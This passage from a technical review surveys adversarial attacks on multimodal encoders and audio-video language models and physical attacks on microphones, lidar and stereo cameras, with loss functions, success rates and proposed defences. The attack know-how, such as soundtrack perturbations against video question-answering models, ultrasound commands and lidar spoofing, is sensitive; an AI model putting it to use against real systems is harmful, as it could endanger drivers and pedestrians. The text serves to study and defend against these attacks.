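A later study, *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested illusions between the same four encoders at 8/255 and did not reproduce the pattern in the transfer table. All twelve pairs had success rates between 25% and 35%, and related encoders had no advantage. The rate from ImageBind to OpenCLIP-ViT was 29%, compared with 100% in the table, and the rate from ImageBind to AudioCLIP was 33%, compared with 0%. Halving the budget could explain the first difference but not the second. A smaller set of possible labels could raise every rate by making accidental hits more likely. Until someone repeats both tests with the same labels, budget and version of AudioCLIP, the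 evidence that illusions transfer better between related encoders comes mainly from the older experiment.

### Choosing the target more carefully

Dou and colleagues argued that the modality gap makes a text a poor target for an image. Their attack, CrossFire, first converts the text into the modality of the file that the attacker will alter, using one generator for pictures and another for sound. It then moves the altered file towards the generated one. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the loss is

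$$\big\|\hat f(t_v) - \hat f(v+\delta)\big\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\big(\hat f(t_v),\, \hat f(v+\delta)\big)$$

where $v$ is the original file, $t_v$ the generated target and $\hat f$ the scaled vector. Minimising this is the same as minimising the loss for illusions. The only real change is the target.

When ImageNet photographs were altered within a limit of 16/255 to match the target "A huge tiger", the downstream generator produced a picture classified as a tiger in 98% of cases with CrossFire and 51% with the older attack. The language model mentioned a tiger in 87% and 47% of cases, respectively. For AudioCaps recordings altered within a limit of 0.01, the rates for pictures were 87% and 19%. An image generator that works with image vectors can evidently use an image-like vector better than one close to a text's vector.

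These tests were narrow, with a single target animal and a classifier that had to choose from a list of ten animals. When the target was "A dog is playing ball", only 56% of the pictures and 14% of the texts contained both elements. One set of numbers also calls for caution, because CrossFire's success rates for pictures and its similarity scores on AudioCaps remained identical to two decimal places at every budget when the group replaced ImageBind with AudioCLIP. That is hard to explain for two encoders that process sound differently.

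In what the paper calls a black-box test, the attacker used ImageBind and the downstream system used OpenCLIP. CrossFire still reached 92% for pictures and 81% for text. This fits the older transfer table, because ImageBind is derived from CLIP, but it provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated encoders.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues obtained much poorer results with CrossFire. It succeeded in an average of 35% of classification attempts, compared with 93% for illusions, and never succeeded in text-to-image search. The difference in tasks may explain this. To come first in a search, an altered picture has to match the query better than every genuine photograph in the collection. CrossFire makes the picture resemble an ordinary image of the target, so it has no advantage over real ones. An illusion is made to match the text itself, so it can come closer than any genuine photograph.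 If so, the attacker's best target depends on what the second stage does with the vector.

### When the attacker doesn't know the exact words

An illusion aims at one sentence, and the attacker can seldom predict exactly what a user will type. An image aligned with "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for those words but much lower for "A walking elephant". Let $z$ be the vector of a random description of the same subject, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average of all such vectors. Even if an illusion matches one random description perfectly, its expected similarity to another is only

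$$\|\mu\|^2 = 1 - \text{tr}\big(\text{Var}[z]\big)$$

The more the descriptions vary, the less a single target is worth.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore aimed at many descriptions at once. Their proxy attack uses $N_c$ sample texts $\hat y_j$ and also keeps the altered image near $N_s$ genuine images $\hat x_i$ of the target:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; 1 - \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} \cos\big(f_S(x+\delta),\, f_T(\hat y_j)\big) + \frac{\alpha}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \big\|f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(\hat x_i)\big\|_2$$

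Here $f_S$ is the network for the altered input, $f_T$ is the one for the texts, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second part. The group kept the sample texts separate from the test texts. The next table gives the share of altered inputs that ranked first in a search with an unseen query. The budget was 8/255 for images and 0.01 for sound.

| Search | Aimed at one text | Aimed at many texts |
|---|---|---|
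| Images, MSCOCO, ImageBind | 20.3% | 71.3% |
| Images, MSCOCO, LanguageBind | 29.4% | 87.1% |
| Images, MSCOCO, One-PEACE | 9.6% | 30.7% |
| Sound, XmediaNet | 0.3% | 65.3% |

Classification was easier to attack than search, because descriptions of a class vary less than search queries. The older attack succeeded in 93% of classification cases and the new one in 98%. One-PEACE, an encoder for images, sound and text, was the hardest to attack in search. Its vectors are more spread out, which makes the sample texts less representative of what users will type.

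When the group added altered images equal in number to 1% of the MSCOCO collection, the share of ImageBind searches that returned the correct picture first fell from 41.0% to 20.0%. The same number of older illusions reduced it only to 37.4%.

The second part of the loss is there because illusions stand out. They lie near texts, in a region where genuine images rarely fall, and simple outlier detectors ranked them among the most suspicious 1% or so of inputs. The group analysed this conflict in a simplified setting where the attacker can choose the vector $v$ freely. Suppose the average squared distance of $v$ from genuine images may be at most $\beta$. The smallest possible average squared distance from the target texts is then

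$$\Big(\max\big\{\|\Delta\| - \sqrt{\beta - \sigma_S},\; 0\big\}\Big)^2 + \sigma_T$$

where $\Delta$ is the modality gap, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ measure how widely the images and texts vary. The best vector starts at the centre of the images and moves straight towards the centre of the texts until it reaches the limit. A wider gap therefore makes it harder to match the texts and still look like an image. In practice, the attack did both fairly well. After outlier filtering, 84% of attempts at classification still succeeded, compared with 20% for the older attack.

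Altered text was less effective than altered images or sound. The proxy attack succeeded in 37% of classification attempts when it changed at most 10% of the words, whereas altered recordings succeeded every time. An attacker can adjust pixels or a waveform by tiny amounts, but has to replace whole words in a text. For these methods, whether the input is continuous seems to matter more than whether it is visual.

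### Altering only the sound of a video

One modality can also affect another without a common vector space. Models that answer questions about videos pass audio and video to a language model, which combines them through attention. *SoundBreak* (2026) studies attacks that alter the soundtrack but not the pictures or the question. The attacker has full access to the model and computes one perturbation to use on many recordings.

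The experiments compare six objectives, each aimed at a different part of the model, and a seventh attack that combines them. For example, the objective for the audio encoder $f_a$ minimises

$$\cos\big(f_a(x_a+\delta),\; f_a(x_a)\big)$$

where $x_a$ is the original sound. Pulfer and colleagues used nearly the same loss on vision encoders. The table gives results for the model VideoLLaMA2 on three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions about videos (AVQA), questions about musical performances (Music-AVQA) and written descriptions of videos (AVSD). The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

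| Aim of the optimisation | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| Change the audio encoder's vectors | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% | 7.9% | 49.3% |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 9.8% | 43.9% |
| Make attention random | 17.2% | 9.8% | 45.7% |
| Change the language model's internal vectors | 15.1% | 10.3% | 41.5% |
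| All six together | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% |

The audio encoder is the most vulnerable part on AVQA. Lowering the probability of the correct answer is the most direct way to pursue the attacker's goal, but it worked in only a tenth of cases. Other perturbations did far more damage, so the optimisation must have stopped well short of the best one.

The rates on Music-AVQA are low for every objective, probably because the perturbations were computed on AVQA. A perturbation computed on Music-AVQA itself with the encoder objective reached 89.1% there. So a perturbation works on new recordings of a similar kind, but not on every kind of sound. On AVSD, all the rates fall within a fairly narrow range and a language model judged the answers, so some of the changes in the answers may have little to do with the particular objective.

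The high rates also don't show how the sound caused the errors. A model that has lost useful sound will get some questions wrong even if it interprets the pictures perfectly. A comparison with a silent soundtrack would show whether the altered sound disrupts the model's use of the video, if questions answerable from the pictures alone were scored separately.

The perturbations in *SoundBreak* were not necessarily quiet either. The paper describes attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0 dB as low in distortion, but at 0 dB the perturbation has as much energy as the original sound. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper at 40 dB, where the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the sound's energy. *SoundBreak*'s other measure, LPIPS, comes from vision and compares images using the features of a neural network. The paper applies it to spectrograms, but a small difference between two spectrograms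 by that measure doesn't guarantee that listeners would hear a small difference.

The researchers also computed attacks on two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, and tested whether perturbations made for one model worked on others. Transfer was limited between models and between encoders. Success rates against Whisper depended mainly on the perturbation's strength and exceeded 97% only under severe distortion. At that level, a perturbation may simply act as loud noise.

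### What crosses from one modality to another

In all these experiments, the altered file stays in its own modality. A perturbed image affects tasks that involve text or sound only through the vector that the image network produces from it. The ImageBind experiments clearly show this cross-modal effect for an attacker who has the encoder's weights.

These tests don't show that a perturbation computed for an image would also work when added to a sound or a point cloud. ImageBind's networks for images and sound have different weights, and the attack uses the gradient of only one of them. Contrastive training brings the two networks' outputs together for matching inputs, but it doesn't require the networks to be sensitive to the same small changes in the input. CrossFire converts the target from one modality to another before the attack begins, but it never moves a perturbation between modalities.

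ImageBind would allow a direct test of whether attacks carry over from images to sound, since it receives sound as a spectrogram, a grid like an image. Researchers could compute one universal perturbation on photographs, resize it to fit the spectrogram and add it to many recordings. They would then compare its effect with the effects of random noise of the same size and of a universal perturbation computed on spectrograms. If the image perturbation did no more harm than the noise, the weakness would be specific to each network. A model that processes images and sound with the same weights would be a more demanding case, because both inputs could share a sensitivity in the common layers.

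There is even less evidence for lidar and depth sensing. ImageBind can also take depth maps, but Liao and colleagues did not attack that input. Their point clouds came from design files that describe an object from all sides, whereas a real lidar records only the surfaces that face it.

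## Physical tests on microphones, lidar and depth cameras

A physical attacker can change the sound or light that reaches a sensor but can't directly edit the resulting waveform or point cloud. Some physical attacks start with an adversarial example computed in software and try to preserve its effect when the sensor records it, as Athalye and colleagues did with their printed turtle. Others make the sensor record false data, which the model may then process correctly.

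An attack exploits a weakness of the model if a faultless model would have given the right answer from the same recorded data. The turtle attack did this, since a faultless classifier would have called the turtle a turtle. If a faultless model would also be wrong, the attack exploited the measurement, and research on image classifiers does little to explain it.

### Adversarial sound in a room

When a loudspeaker plays an adversarial sound $x+\delta$, the microphone records

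$$y = h * (x+\delta) + n$$

where $n$ is noise and $h$ is the room's impulse response, the series of echoes that a single click would produce. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. Blurring a picture is the same operation. If the echoes last half a second, each recorded value at 16 kHz mixes in up to 8,000 earlier ones.

A sound wave at 4 kHz is about 8.6 centimetres long, so an echo that travels 4.3 centimetres farther than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels it. Moving the microphone by the width of a hand changes which frequencies cancel, so a perturbation that depends on the exact waveform will fail.

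The remedy comes directly from vision. Attackers optimise over many rooms at once, just as Athalye and colleagues optimised over viewpoints and lighting:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{h,n}\big[\ell(h * (x+\delta) + n,\; t)\big]$$

with $t$ the target sentence and $\ell$ the recogniser's loss. This is the method behind the room-proof attack of Qin and colleagues, and *Imperio* and the later work on wav2vec reported success with real playback. A person who listened to the microphone's recording would not hear the target sentence, so the recogniser is at fault, and this counts as method transfer. As with the printed patch, the attack has to become more conspicuous to survive outside the file.

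### Ultrasound and light that become speech

A microphone can also record speech that nobody in the room could hear. Ideally, its output would be proportional to the sound pressure $s$. Real microphones and their amplifiers deviate slightly from this, and the simplest description of the deviation adds a squared term:

$$\text{output} = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

Suppose an attacker plays a tone above the range of hearing, with frequency $f_c$ and amplitude $A$, and makes its strength follow a spoken command $m(t)$. The pressure is $s = A\,(1+m)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. Because the square of a cosine is half a constant plus half a cosine at twice the frequency, the squared term contains

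$$\frac{b A^2}{2}\,(1+m)^2 = \frac{b A^2}{2} + b A^2\, m + \frac{b A^2}{2}\, m^2$$

DolphinAttack showed in 2017 that commercial voice assistants can pick up spoken commands transmitted as ultrasound. The microphone's nonlinear response reproduces the command at ordinary speech frequencies, with some distortion. The device filters out the remaining very high-frequency components before it digitises the signal.

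The formula also suggests why range is a problem for the attacker. The amplitude of the recovered speech is proportional to $A^2$, so if the ultrasound loses half its amplitude on the way to the microphone, the speech loses three quarters. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than audible sound. Playing the signal louder helps only up to a point, because the loudspeaker's response also has a squared term, which makes the loudspeaker begin to produce the command audibly.

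An attacker can also use light to send commands to a microphone. Light can reach the diaphragm and electronics through the microphone's opening, and many small microphones respond to changes in its intensity with an electrical signal. If a laser's brightness follows a spoken command, so does the microphone's output. Light Commands used this effect against voice assistants. A laser beam spreads far less than sound and passes through windows, but it needs careful aim and a clear line of sight to the microphone.

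In both cases, a person who played back the recording would hear the command. The recogniser correctly transcribes what it receives, and a better recogniser would probably make the attack easier. The attack uses no gradient, surrogate model or perturbation budget. Whether it works on another device depends on the microphone, not on how similar the two recognisers are, so the low transfer rates between copies of DeepSpeech do not protect against it.

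### False echoes

By default, a lidar can't distinguish its own light from an attacker's, so a false pulse only has to arrive at the right moment. A pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires creates a false point 10 metres away. From published measurements, You and colleagues took placement errors of about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans, which correspond to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

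In the first demonstrations, attackers could place a few hundred false points in a lidar scan. Cao and colleagues had to use an optimisation method borrowed from vision to arrange such points so that Apollo's network mistook a small cluster for a vehicle. A detector that made no errors would have rejected the cluster as too small to be a vehicle.

Later equipment made the arrangement of the fake points much less important. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spoofer Sato and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024 can falsify 99% of the points within 83 degrees, or about 7,000 points. At 5 metres, that angle spans almost 9 metres, compared with 70 centimetres for the 2019 spoofer. An attacker who can fake a wall across the road doesn't have to search for the few points that confuse a particular network, because any detector that reports walls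 should report the fake one.

Such figures depend on the lidar. The attacker has to know the order in which the sensor scans its surroundings, and some newer models vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, which makes false echoes harder to place. A moving vehicle is also harder to hit, because the spoofer has to keep its beam on a sensor the size of a mug. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at NDSS in 2025, addressed spoofing at high speeds and long distances. In 2025, Nagata and colleagues used equipment that could follow a moving target outdoors at up to 50 metres.

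### Drowning out the real echo

An attacker can also make real objects disappear from the point cloud by flooding the sensor with pulses. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, describe the light that one receiver records over time as a sum:

$$A(t) = L(t) + F(t) + N(t)$$

Here $L$ is the real echo, $F$ the attacker's train of pulses and $N$ noise. The lidar then keeps only the highest peak. One of the attacker's pulses is nearly always higher than the real echo, because the pulses come straight from a laser, while the echo is only the small part of the light that returns after an object scatters it in all directions. The lidar therefore reports a point at the distance implied by that pulse's arrival time. These distances are practically random because the pulses are not synchronised with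 the lidar.

The attack leaves a pedestrian's points in the scan but scatters them along their beams, which is the shifting that You and colleagues simulated. It needs much less precise timing than a false wall does. Nagata and colleagues report that the best version in 2024 removed almost all real points within 80 degrees. Even a faultless detector could not find the pedestrian, because the point cloud no longer contains a person's shape.

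Yoshida and colleagues noticed that a lidar under attack still records the real echo in $A(t)$ and loses it only at the last step, when it selects the highest peak. Modern lidars also fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same times, while the timing of the real echoes varies with the distance to each surface. The group trained a neural network to label every moment of the recording as background, real echo or attack. The defence then masks the attack and takes the highest remaining peak.

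They trained the network entirely on simulated recordings and built it into a lidar that a manufacturer had adapted to output full waveforms. In real jamming tests, it recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the scene was static and 73% while driving. Simply subtracting what the receivers had in common did not work because it left some false pulses in place and often flagged real echoes. The result is encouraging for future sensors, but most lidars on the road today discard the waveform, and without it the false points look statistically the same as real ones.

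### Mirrors

Mirrors mislead a lidar with its own light. The sensor assumes that each pulse travels to a surface and back in a straight line. If a mirror at distance $d_{LM}$ deflects the pulse to an object a further $d_{MS}$ away, and the echo returns by the same route, the computed distance is

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

When a mirror deflects a lidar pulse onto another surface, the lidar places the point along the original beam, at the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to that surface. With the mirror 6 metres from the vehicle and a wall 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom surface appears 10 metres from the vehicle, behind the mirror. If the deflected pulse never returns, the lidar records empty space.

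Yahia and colleagues tested both effects with a lidar on the roof of a vehicle in a closed car park. To hide an obstacle, they set up a mirror between the stationary vehicle and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried, in two runs of ten seconds each. A sheet of cardboard would also have hidden the cone, but the lidar would have detected the cardboard itself, whereas with the mirror the road appeared open in the scan.

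To create a phantom, the test vehicle drove towards an angled mirror at 8 km/h. False points appeared behind the mirror in every trial. Larger mirrors produced more of them, until the cluster was roughly the size and shape of a vehicle. The phantom appeared only within a range of distances that depended on the mirror's angle and area. At some angles it appeared suddenly and close to the vehicle, and at others it was visible earlier and for longer. Tests at walking or jogging pace don't show how long such a phantom would last at normal road speeds.

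Roboticists have long known that mirrors and glass disturb lidar maps, and Yahia and colleagues used this effect deliberately as an attack. The attack does not involve a learned model. The echoes are real reflections of the lidar's own pulses, so a sensor that checks whether a pulse is its own would accept them.

### Objects and gaps shaped by optimisation

The adversarial patch has a closer relative in lidar. A patch works through colour, which a lidar hardly measures, so the attacker has to optimise a shape instead. In general terms, one looks for a shape $S$ that minimises the detector's confidence $D$ that a real object is present, averaged over viewpoints $v$:

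$$\hat S = \arg\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[D(R(S, v))\big]$$

where $R$ simulates the point cloud that a lidar at viewpoint $v$ would record. Moving a surface slightly changes the measured distance slightly, so the simulation itself has a useful gradient, although the detector's cells may still block it. The structure is the same as in the attack on the turtle. Yahia and colleagues cite earlier attacks with 3D-printed objects and printed road patterns made to exploit particular perception models. These reached indoor or outdoor tests with real sensors.

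*Invisible but Detected* presents a variation called Shadow Hack, which creates artificial gaps in the point cloud. Every real object leaves a gap behind it because lidar beams cannot pass through. Detectors don't report these gaps, but the gaps affect their detections. The attack lays materials that a lidar can't measure properly, such as mirrored sheets, on the ground, and optimises the position and size of the resulting gaps to maximise the detector's error.

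In simulation, the mirrored-sheet attack succeeded every time at distances between 11 and 21 metres on several models. In physical tests at 10 metres, the best success rates were 100% against PointPillars and 98% against SECOND-IoU. The sheets removed nearly all points from the area they covered at distances of 1 to 14 metres, which helps explain why the physical results matched the simulation so closely. A mirrored sheet either returns an echo or doesn't, so it has no equivalent of the faded colours and changed lighting that spoil a printed picture.

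Of the lidar attacks so far, Shadow Hack is the clearest case of a vision method carried over to a real sensor. It uses the sensor's physics only to create a gap in the lidar data. A faultless detector would not be misled by that gap, since a gap is not an object.

### Displacing a vehicle on its map

Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. The software compares each new scan with previous scans or a stored map, and looks for the position and orientation $T$ at which the two fit best. This is called scan matching. Software that also builds the map as it goes is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). None of these steps requires a trained network.

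Nagata and colleagues wanted to know which points such software depends on. A common way to find the best fit is to improve an estimate of $T$ step by step:

$$H = \sum_i J_i^{T} J_i, \qquad \delta T = H^{-1} b$$

where $J_i$ describes how the mismatch at point $i$ changes when the vehicle's assumed position changes, and $b$ collects the remaining mismatches. The matrix $H$ measures how firmly the scan fixes the position in each direction. In a long, bare tunnel, the walls fix the sideways position well, but the scan looks the same a metre farther on. $H$ then has an eigenvalue close to zero for the lengthwise direction, and small errors there produce large steps.

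The group scored each point by how much it contributes to the weakest direction,

$$I_i = \big|\,u \cdot v_i\,\big|$$

with $u$ the direction that the whole scan fixes least and $v_i$ the direction that point $i$ fixes most. A place is vulnerable when the high-scoring points lie close together as seen from the lidar, so that one spoofer can cover them all. Open areas with a single building are like this. A street with buildings on all sides is not.

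Like many attacks on image classifiers, this one uses derivatives to find where a disturbance does the most damage, but here they are derivatives of a geometric procedure. The attacker doesn't know which matching software the victim runs, so the group computed the scores with one method, which played the role of a surrogate model, and tested the attack on three others.

In simulation, the spoofer's placement made a large difference. The group found good places for it by working out from several scans which object the vehicle relied on. A removal attack from these places caused an average position error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random places. Putting the spoofer at the ten points of the route with the highest scores gave an error of only 0.4 metres. The score seems to indicate where along its route a vehicle is vulnerable, not where the spoofer should be placed.

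They also state that errors stayed low wherever a place scored below a certain threshold, but in their own table, one of the nine combinations of software and attack produced an error of 7.7 metres just below that threshold.

The physical test used a ground robot that drove outdoors past a spoofer. These are the errors in the position that the software computed:

| Localisation software | Attack that removes points | Attack that adds a false wall |
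|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main result, errors above 4.2 metres for all three programs, holds only for removal. Even the smallest error in the table is nearly four times the 0.74 metres that would bring a car to the edge of its highway lane, according to work the group cites. But the robot used only lidar, while a road vehicle would normally also use motion sensors and satellite positioning. The group also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres so that parts of the route would have few features, which helps the attacker.

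In the simulation of individual places, false walls did more damage than removal, but on the robot removal did more. Synchronisation problems meant that the real spoofer could fill only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers with false points. An attack that needs precise timing loses more of its effect outside simulation than one that only has to produce noise.

### A false wall that moves

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) addresses streets and interiors with many features, where the older attack mostly failed. That attack spoofed a curved wall around the vehicle, which pulls the position estimate in many directions at once. These pulls largely cancel, and the real features outweigh what remains. A flat wall or a corner instead pulls the estimate consistently in one direction.

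The second change was to let the wall approach and recede. Matching software pairs each point with the nearest point of the earlier scan, and a wall that comes closer looks the same as a vehicle driving towards a wall. If the wall jumps too far, however, the software rejects the pair as an error. With $\Delta t$ the time between scans and $M$ the largest distance at which the software still accepts a match, the speed $v$ of the false wall has to satisfy

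$$v \cdot \Delta t \le M$$

At ten scans per second, this allows a speed of 10 metres per second for a threshold of 1 metre and 5 metres per second for a threshold of half a metre. In simulation, the error peaked at 9.8 and 4.9 metres per second respectively. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it means a stricter threshold limits how fast an attacker can move the wall.

The group counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. In simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three routes in a public dataset, the moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time and the fixed curved wall 22.8%. Flat walls and corners still worked when the spoofer covered only about half the angle that the curved wall needed.

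In an indoor test with a real lidar and a real spoofer, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs tested. The group calculated this rate by running the software 100 times on each recording with different random seeds, so it measures how reliably the software fails on those recordings, not how often a new physical attempt would succeed. The sensor was also an older design with a known scan pattern.

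Two of the three programs combine lidar with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The group suggested this combination in 2025 as a possible protection, but blending the two evidently isn't enough. The group now proposes computing motion separately from each sensor and ignoring the lidar when the results disagree. In simulation, 96% of this method's alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. Tuning the alarm for an unknown route remains difficult.

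### Stripes in front of a stereo camera

To find the disparity, stereo software tries many shifts between the left and right images and chooses the one at which they fit best. On a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels, several shifts fit equally well. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns) \qquad \text{for every whole number } n$$

where $C$ is the mismatch at pixel $x$ for disparity $d$. Take the example camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and half a metre between the lenses, and an obstacle 10 metres away that carries stripes repeating every 10 pixels. The correct disparity is 35.

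| Chosen disparity | Error in stripes | Computed depth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 2 too few | 23.3 m |
| 25 pixels | 1 too few | 14.0 m |
| 35 pixels | none | 10.0 m |
| 45 pixels | 1 too many | 7.8 m |
| 55 pixels | 2 too many | 6.4 m |

The same error in stripes moves the obstacle farther away than it brings it nearer, because depth is inversely proportional to disparity. It is also useful to write the result in metres. Stripes that repeat every $P$ metres on the obstacle repeat every $fP/Z$ pixels in the image, where $Z$ is the true depth and $f$ the focal length. With $B$ the distance between the lenses, the false depth is

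$$Z' = \frac{fB}{fB/Z + n\,fP/Z} = \frac{Z}{1 + nP/B}$$

for any $n$ that leaves the disparity positive. The focal length cancels. A mismatch by one stripe multiplies the distance by a fixed factor, so the error in metres grows with the distance.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to control the depth that stereo systems estimate. With a ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made real obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. An obstacle that appeared 12 metres closer must have been more than 12 metres from the camera.

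When all the candidates fit equally well, the group attributes the choice between them to how cameras sample a scene into pixels and to the calibration that lines up the two images. In a constructed example of the sampling effect, the true disparity is 35.4 pixels and the pattern repeats every 9.8 pixels, so the disparity two stripes further on is exactly 55. Software that compares whole-pixel shifts finds a perfect fit at 55 and a slightly worse one at 35, so it reports a distance of 6.4 metres instead of the true 9.9. Someone who controls the pattern can influence which candidate the software chooses.

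The group made the patterns without gradients or a learned model. The patterns worked against two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), a system that combines stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera, Intel's RealSense D435. Wong and colleagues had attacked PSMNet with tiny pixel changes, whereas the stripes work because they look alike. A neural network compares learned features instead of raw pixels, but identical stripes also have nearly identical features. Even a perfect matcher could not choose between them using the stripes alone, and would have to rely on the pattern's edges or surroundings.

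This looks like very successful transfer between models, although the attack used no surrogate model. The systems all solve the same geometric problem, which is inherently ambiguous. Patches optimised on particular networks transfer less well. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) compared patches aimed at different stages of stereo matching and found that they transferred poorly between network designs.

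In *DepthVanish*, by contrast, a patch with a plain repeating pattern had practically no effect, and the predicted depth was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. The paper concludes that simple repetition creates too little ambiguity within a small patch, and optimises the structure of the pattern instead. Bhupathiraju and colleagues may have succeeded because they chose patterns to suit the camera's sampling, or because their patterns covered more of the obstacle. The second explanation is doubtful, because a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, according to the University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Testing both kinds of pattern on the same networks would settle the question.

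In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car appear closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says in the release that the same errors can occur naturally. Fences and other regularly spaced objects have the necessary pattern.

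Existing defences did not help, according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues. Their own defence uses the similarity scores that stereo matching already computes. When several shifts score almost equally well, the software can detect a repeating pattern and avoid choosing a wrong depth. They also modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle, but the university gives no figures for the results, so it is unclear how much of the error remains.

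### Lights and lenses

Two lamps can confuse a stereo camera in the same way as two stripes. In *DoubleStar* (2021), the attacker points one lamp at each lens. Both lamps appear in both images, but the lamp aimed at a lens looks brighter in that lens's image. The software treats the brightest spots in the two images as the same object, although they come from different lamps. The lines of sight to these spots cross well in front of the lamps, and a false obstacle appears there. The formula for the stripes applies, with the distance between the lamps, $w$, in place of $nP$. For the example camera, lamps 30 metres away and 1 metre apart would produce a false obstacle at 10 metres.

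The paper also uses the glowing discs that strong light produces inside a lens. The software matches these discs across the two images too, even though they don't correspond to anything in the scene.

Networks that estimate depth from a single image can be attacked in a different way, because they rely partly on how large familiar objects look. An object of height $h$ at distance $Z$ spans $fh/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If a lens in front of the camera magnifies the image 1.25 times, a car at 20 metres looks as large as one at 16, and a network that relies on size should report about 16. Researchers have misled such networks this way with both a smartphone camera and a vehicle's camera. The network's estimate would be reasonable if the camera were unaltered, which a careful person looking at the same photograph would also assume.

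### One film for two sensors

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented "Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors" at VehicleSec, a USENIX symposium on vehicle security. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker sticks a special tape over the lidar or the camera. This requires touching the vehicle, but both sensors are accessible from outside. *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), a report in the trade magazine Elektronikpraxis on work at the Technical University of Munich, warns that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents.

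The name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to come. If so, it is easy to see why one principle would serve both sensors. A camera infers direction from the pixel that the light strikes, and a lidar infers it from the direction in which it sent the pulse. Neither can detect a bend in the light's path right in front of the sensor. A film that deflects light by an angle $\beta$ displaces everything at distance $d$ sideways by

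$$\Delta = d \tan\beta$$

A 2-degree deflection would shift a point sideways by 70 centimetres at 20 metres and by 1.7 metres at 50 metres. A lidar would still measure the distance almost correctly, because the pulse and its echo pass through the film along the same path. In the example camera, the whole picture would move by 24 pixels.

Even a faultless detector would report every car and pedestrian in the displaced scene in the wrong place. The attacker does not need to know which models the vehicle runs, or whether they are learned at all. This kind of attack carries over from one sensor to another because both depend on light travelling in straight lines, not because image networks and point-cloud networks are similar. If someone covered the camera and the lidar with films that bend light equally, both sensors would give the same wrong position.

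## Tests on complete systems with several sensors

An attack on one sensor may do no harm if another sensor contradicts it. Self-driving vehicles usually combine camera and lidar data, which is called sensor fusion, and many researchers have regarded this as a general defence. According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), this view assumes that some method of combining the sensors can rely on the one that is still correct, as long as an attacker can't deceive them all at once. A sticker, for example, changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it hardly affects a lidar.

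The argument shows that a suitable method exists, not that a vehicle uses it. If the lidar reports an obstacle and the camera reports an empty road, the software has to decide which to believe. Suppose an attacker can make either sensor fail half the time, and the two fail independently:

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Chance of hiding a real obstacle | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
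| One sensor is enough | 25% | 75% |
| Both sensors must agree | 75% | 25% |

With a single sensor, both chances would be 50%. Under either rule, the second sensor makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier. An object that misleads both sensors breaks the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

Fusion also adds processing steps that an attacker can target. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists the steps that align features from different sensors, project them into a common view, and make the final decision.

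### Combining camera and lidar data

In late fusion, separate networks process the camera and lidar data, and the software then merges their lists of objects. Cao, Wang and colleagues studied two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.AI, which merged these lists with fixed rules. Such rules are easier to check than a neural network.

Other detectors combine the features of both sensors inside one network, before either has produced a list of objects. To do so, the software has to work out which part of the image belongs to each lidar point. A point $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres up or down and $Z$ metres ahead of the camera appears at the pixel

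$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

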